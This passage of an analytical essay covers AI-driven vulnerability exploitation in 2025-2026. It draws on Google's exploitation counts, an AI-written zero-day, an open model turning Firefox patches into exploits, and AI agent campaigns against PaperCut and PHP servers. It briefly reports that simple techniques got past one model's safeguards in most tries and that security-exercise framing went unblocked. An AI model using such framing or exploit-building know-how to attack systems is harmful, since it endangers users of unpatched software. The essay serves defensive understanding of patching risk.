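The broadest data come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google again counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, and as an N-day otherwise.

Monthly disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The monthly averages come from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), and the last three rows below are calculated from Google's totals.

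| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| Flaws that Google rates as high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Flaws with any other rating | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Google attributes most of the growth to N-days, which nearly tripled and account for about 60% of it. The monthly zero-day average depends heavily on August, which had 22. The other seven months averaged nine or ten, hardly more than in 2025. A month with 22 would be very unlikely by chance if zero-days turned up independently, but one attack often uses several, so discovering a few attacks can produce a spike.

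All of the growth was in flaws that Google rates as high risk, meaning that attackers can exploit them reliably, on a wide scale and with a direct effect on the target. Exploitation of other flaws stayed level. Part of this change could come from Google's analysts raising a flaw's rating after seeing attacks on it. But high-risk disclosures also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

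Attackers may have had more flaws to choose from. Disclosures averaged about 7,600 a month in the first eight months of 2026. If a typical month of 2025 had about as many disclosures as January 2026, disclosures rose by half while exploited flaws rose by two thirds. Most of the increase in exploitation could then have come from attackers using the same small share of a larger number of disclosed flaws.

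The US government's figures confirm that the public catalogue of flaws grew. The Record reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by late September, and that experts project 96,000 for the year. CISA's figures are less useful as a check on exploitation. CISA added about 240 flaws to its exploited list in 2025, nearly twice Google's count of 127. CISA adds old flaws when it learns of attacks on them, while Google's total appears to include only flaws disclosed in the period. The gap between the two counts is larger than the increase Google found, so a change within one list is more informative than a comparison between lists.

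### How much of this was AI?

Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to look for new zero-days. This could explain the N-day figures, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

There is better evidence on flaws that AI helped researchers find. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important systems. Its list of AI-discovered flaws is also incomplete, because catalogue entries have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting an entry.

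Attackers can exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. For example, an agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which companies use to give technicians access to their computers. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within the week. Some of them stole data. Google's account doesn't show that these attackers used AI, and Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

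### A zero-day exploit probably written with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with the help of AI. A criminal group had written the exploit for a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web browser, and planned to use it on a large scale. The exploit bypassed the second step of two-factor authentication, so an attacker would presumably still have needed a valid password.

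Based on the code, Google expressed high confidence that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the script had textbook formatting, detailed help text and a severity score that the model had made up. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, quoting Fortune, adds that Google doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it by hand and asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw gives Google's view some support. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a mistaken assumption about trust written into the program, the kind of logic bug that fuzzers usually miss.

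The attack probably did little harm. The group made mistakes in using the exploit, and Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. The group lost its zero-day because Google discovered it, just as the Russian who complained to H. D. Moore in 2006 had lost one because Moore discovered it.

### An open model attacks six Firefox releases

The evidence on N-days is stronger because researchers have tested what a model can do with a public fix. In Anthropic's own study, Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for eight. From 21 Windows kernel patches, it also produced eight complete attacks that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so the Windows results show that keeping code private gives only limited protection.

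But few attackers could use Mythos Preview. Z.ai's GLM 5.3, the Chinese model in Echo's test, is open-weight, so anyone can run it privately. In October, Ament and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reported what the model could do with Firefox's fixes.

Mozilla describes the security fixes in its public source code as ordinary improvements. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), researchers gave GLM 5.3 one Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then gave it no further help. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

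GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt could take up to 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model came out in August, before any of these versions, so its training data could not have included the answers.

The six successes are not fully independent, because the versions came out within six weeks and shared most of their code. For the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 needed an unpublished vulnerability as well as the published fixes to reach the file. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. The experiment therefore measures a combination of exploiting fixes and finding zero-days. Runs in which the model couldn't see the fixes would help separate the two.

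The $1,000 figure also excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from scratch would need some of that preparation, but could then reuse it for every new version. A real attacker must also avoid detection and get people to visit the page.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

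None of the companies that served the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. Anthropic tested the same weakness in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic's result agrees with Epoch's experience, though the company competes with Z.ai. Safeguards matter less for an open model, since someone who runs it privately can change it.

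Mythos Preview's limited release gave defenders a head start, during which Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM 5.3's weights were released less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In the illustrative model above, a five-month head start for defenders lowers the peak number of old bugs in attackers' hands from 250 to about 20. But defenders produce fixes during such a head start, and GLM 5.3 used fixes like these to attack Firefox.

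### Why a surge of fixes endangers late updaters

A published fix helps an attacker only if the exploit is ready before the victim installs the update. Suppose defenders publish $f$ fixes a day for some program, attackers can turn a share $q$ of them into exploits, and each exploit takes $x$ days. If a machine receives every fix $L$ days after publication, the number of exploitable N-days on it is

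$$M = f\,q\,(L-x)$$

when $L$ is greater than $x$, and zero otherwise. The values below are round numbers for illustration. The last row uses a success rate of 40%, roughly what Xiao and colleagues found for Mythos Preview, and Epoch's limit of two days per exploit.

| Situation | Updates after 1 day | Updates after 7 days | Updates after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fix a day, 5% exploitable, 20 days per exploit | 0 | 0 | 2 |
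| Five fixes a day, 5% exploitable, 20 days per exploit | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five fixes a day, 40% exploitable, 2 days per exploit | 0 | 10 | 116 |

The surge of fixes alone multiplies the exposure of the machine that is slowest to update by five, and better exploit-writing multiplies the result by almost twelve. The machine that updates after a week was safe before and now has ten exploitable flaws. The machine that updates after a day becomes safer, because the same fixes remove five old flaws every day and it adds none that attackers have had time to exploit.

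The danger grows fastest when $M$ first rises from zero and more slowly after that, because an attacker with one good exploit gains little from the next hundred. People who update after a week see $M$ rise from zero. Lohn and Jackson used a patching model to point to the same problem in 2022, when instant exploits were still hypothetical.

Ament and colleagues worry most about phones and routers, whose updates often take weeks or months. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once for flaws that attackers could combine.

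### Mozilla's response

In *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, Antipov (2026) reports that Mozilla had already seen signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some fixes for bugs that stronger models had found. Mozilla halved its release cycle and now ships updates every week. It has also gone back to keeping the tests for its security fixes private until the patch ships, because a test for an old bug can show an attacker how to trigger it. Braun and Kerschbaumer add that Mozilla restricts access to the bug reports until most users have the update.

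Firefox 159 fixed the unpublished flaw that GLM 5.3 had relied on. KIberblick reports that Epoch expects the fix to make similar attacks much harder, but did not establish whether they still work.

Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. An attacker who needs one bug to enter the browser and another to escape its sandbox can work out both from the fixes if they are published in the same week. If they are published in separate weeks, the attacker has to find one of the bugs without a fix to learn from.

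Staggering fixes might not have stopped GLM 5.3, which found an unpublished flaw whenever it needed one. The approach will protect users better as fewer undiscovered flaws remain and attackers have more trouble finding the other flaw they need. Holley says Mozilla doesn't want to delay repairs to fit the new schedule, and the company has not announced a starting date. Browsers also need a few days of testing before release, and some users will always update late, so there will always be some delay between a fix becoming public and every user having it.

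### PaperCut: 395 organisations in two days

A criminal campaign had used AI in much the same way two months before Epoch's report. PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage printers. On 27 August 2026, it published emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later, another attacker started work on the same flaws.

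GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through a network of sensors, reconstructed what followed. The attacker probably spoke Russian and used hundreds of AI agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | Attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in, at a victim in Australia |
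| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Main campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 09:30 | 78 break-ins |
| 1 September, end of day | More than 223 PaperCut systems |
| 2 September, 15:46 | At least 440 systems at 395 named organisations |

The victims were in 48 countries, and almost half of the systems belonged to schools and other educational bodies, probably because PaperCut has many customers there. The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 systems. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of only 12 organisations' networks, but the attacker had not followed up on every break-in, so the other 97% of cases were not all failures. At one American high school, full control came seven minutes after the first break-in.

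Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* is a separate investigation based on the attacker's own files. The files trace the agents' work from researching the flaws to carrying out the attacks, including failures and repeated attempts. A person was still involved, since the agents stopped at least once for permission to continue and the files record interruptions by the user.

The agents were also unreliable. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but at least 20 of the 440 systems were in countries on that list.

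Installing the patch within four days would have protected an organisation from this campaign, but not necessarily from whoever was exploiting the flaws before 27 August. Four days is fast compared with the median of 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report. A filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attack. Some victims lost their whole network partly because they had never installed fixes from 2021. A print server that strangers couldn't reach from the internet would not have been an easy target.

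AI probably saved the attackers a day or so of exploit-writing. By 1 September, a public exploit for PaperCut was available through Metasploit, according to SANS (2026), so less capable attackers would soon have had one without AI. AI may have saved far more work afterwards, when the agents had to deal with hundreds of different networks at once. Long before AI, programs such as WannaCry in 2017 could attack many machines automatically, but they followed fixed instructions, whereas these agents found and corrected a fault in their own tools while the campaign was running.

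### PHP: attacks before the fix

PHP is a programming language that many websites run on their servers. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws that let a stranger run code on a server without a password. The flaws affected versions going back to 5.4.0, released in 2012, so they had been part of the latent stock for 14 years. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) describes them as AI-discovered.

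Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before the fix was released. Moses, writing for Amazon, reports that one of the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before disclosure. Amazon couldn't determine whether that attempt would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). In *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the security company OffSeq reports that it saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch and that details of the flaws had leaked.

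The attackers behind the early attempts may have learned of the flaws from the leak, in which case the researchers' discovery created the danger. If they had instead found the flaws themselves, the researchers' rediscovery took away their zero-day. The leak is the more likely source for attempts just before the patch, but either explanation could fit the attempt on 17 October. These accounts contain no evidence that the attackers used AI.

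*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attacks began shortly after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports millions of attempts. Known successes were far fewer, and *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the attackers' success as limited. A week after the fix, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. They had targets in four countries and broke into a network connected to the US government.

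Before 21 October, PHP server owners had no fix to install and could only rely on other protections, such as filtering requests and limiting what a compromised server could reach. Afterwards, they could update, but many servers ran outdated versions. OffSeq lists fixed releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and corrected source code for 7.4 to 8.1, but nothing for the older affected versions. Owners of servers running those would have to move to a newer version, which can break a website written for the old one.

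### Agents that still need people

PaperCut is the clearest case of AI agents carrying out attacks on a large scale, but not the only one. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys captured requests from agents that criminals ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences. The requests contained the agents' working notes from real campaigns. Criminals have also adopted the testing tools Metasploit and Cobalt Strike.

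Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a less impressive campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker directed a DeepSeek model through Telegram messages. The model searched for targets and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from exploitation the attacker carried out by hand.

The flaws may explain the difference between this campaign and PaperCut as much as the models do. The PaperCut attacker had two recent flaws that worked on hundreds of similar servers, so one reliable exploit was enough. Many other targets would require more judgement from the agent.

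### Attacks that nobody saw, and attacks that would have happened anyway

Better detection can raise these counts, as it did in 2025, and defenders now also use AI to find intrusions. If attackers used 16 zero-days a month in both 2025 and 2026, but analysts caught half of them in the first year and about 70% in the second, the monthly count would rise from 8 to 11. An improvement of that size could explain the whole rise in recorded zero-days.

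The growth in N-days is harder to explain this way. If the true number of attacks had stayed constant, analysts would have had to miss at least 64% of exploited N-days in 2025 and hardly any in 2026 to record a rise from 2.5 to 7 a month. That seems unlikely, because defenders know what to look for once a flaw is public. The rise in N-day exploitation is probably real, though its cause is less certain.

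Better-hidden attacks would bias the record in the other direction. Blackpoint Cyber could read the PaperCut attacker's files because the attacker had left the server exposed. Google linked the May exploit to AI partly because it still contained an invented severity score. A more careful attacker would leave neither clue, and analysts would count the same attack without linking it to AI. If a government found a zero-day with AI and used it against a few people, the attack might not appear in any count.

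Estimating AI's effect also requires guessing what attackers would have done without it. In the PaperCut case, the exploit was public, so attackers would probably have broken into some of the 395 organisations anyway. But they might have done so a few days later, which would have given organisations more time to install the patch. Comparing similar flaws might give a better estimate. If AI is shortening the time to exploitation, attacks should now begin sooner after a fix than they did for flaws of similar severity and popularity in 2024. If attackers merely have more flaws to choose from, the number of attacks should rise without the delay getting shorter.
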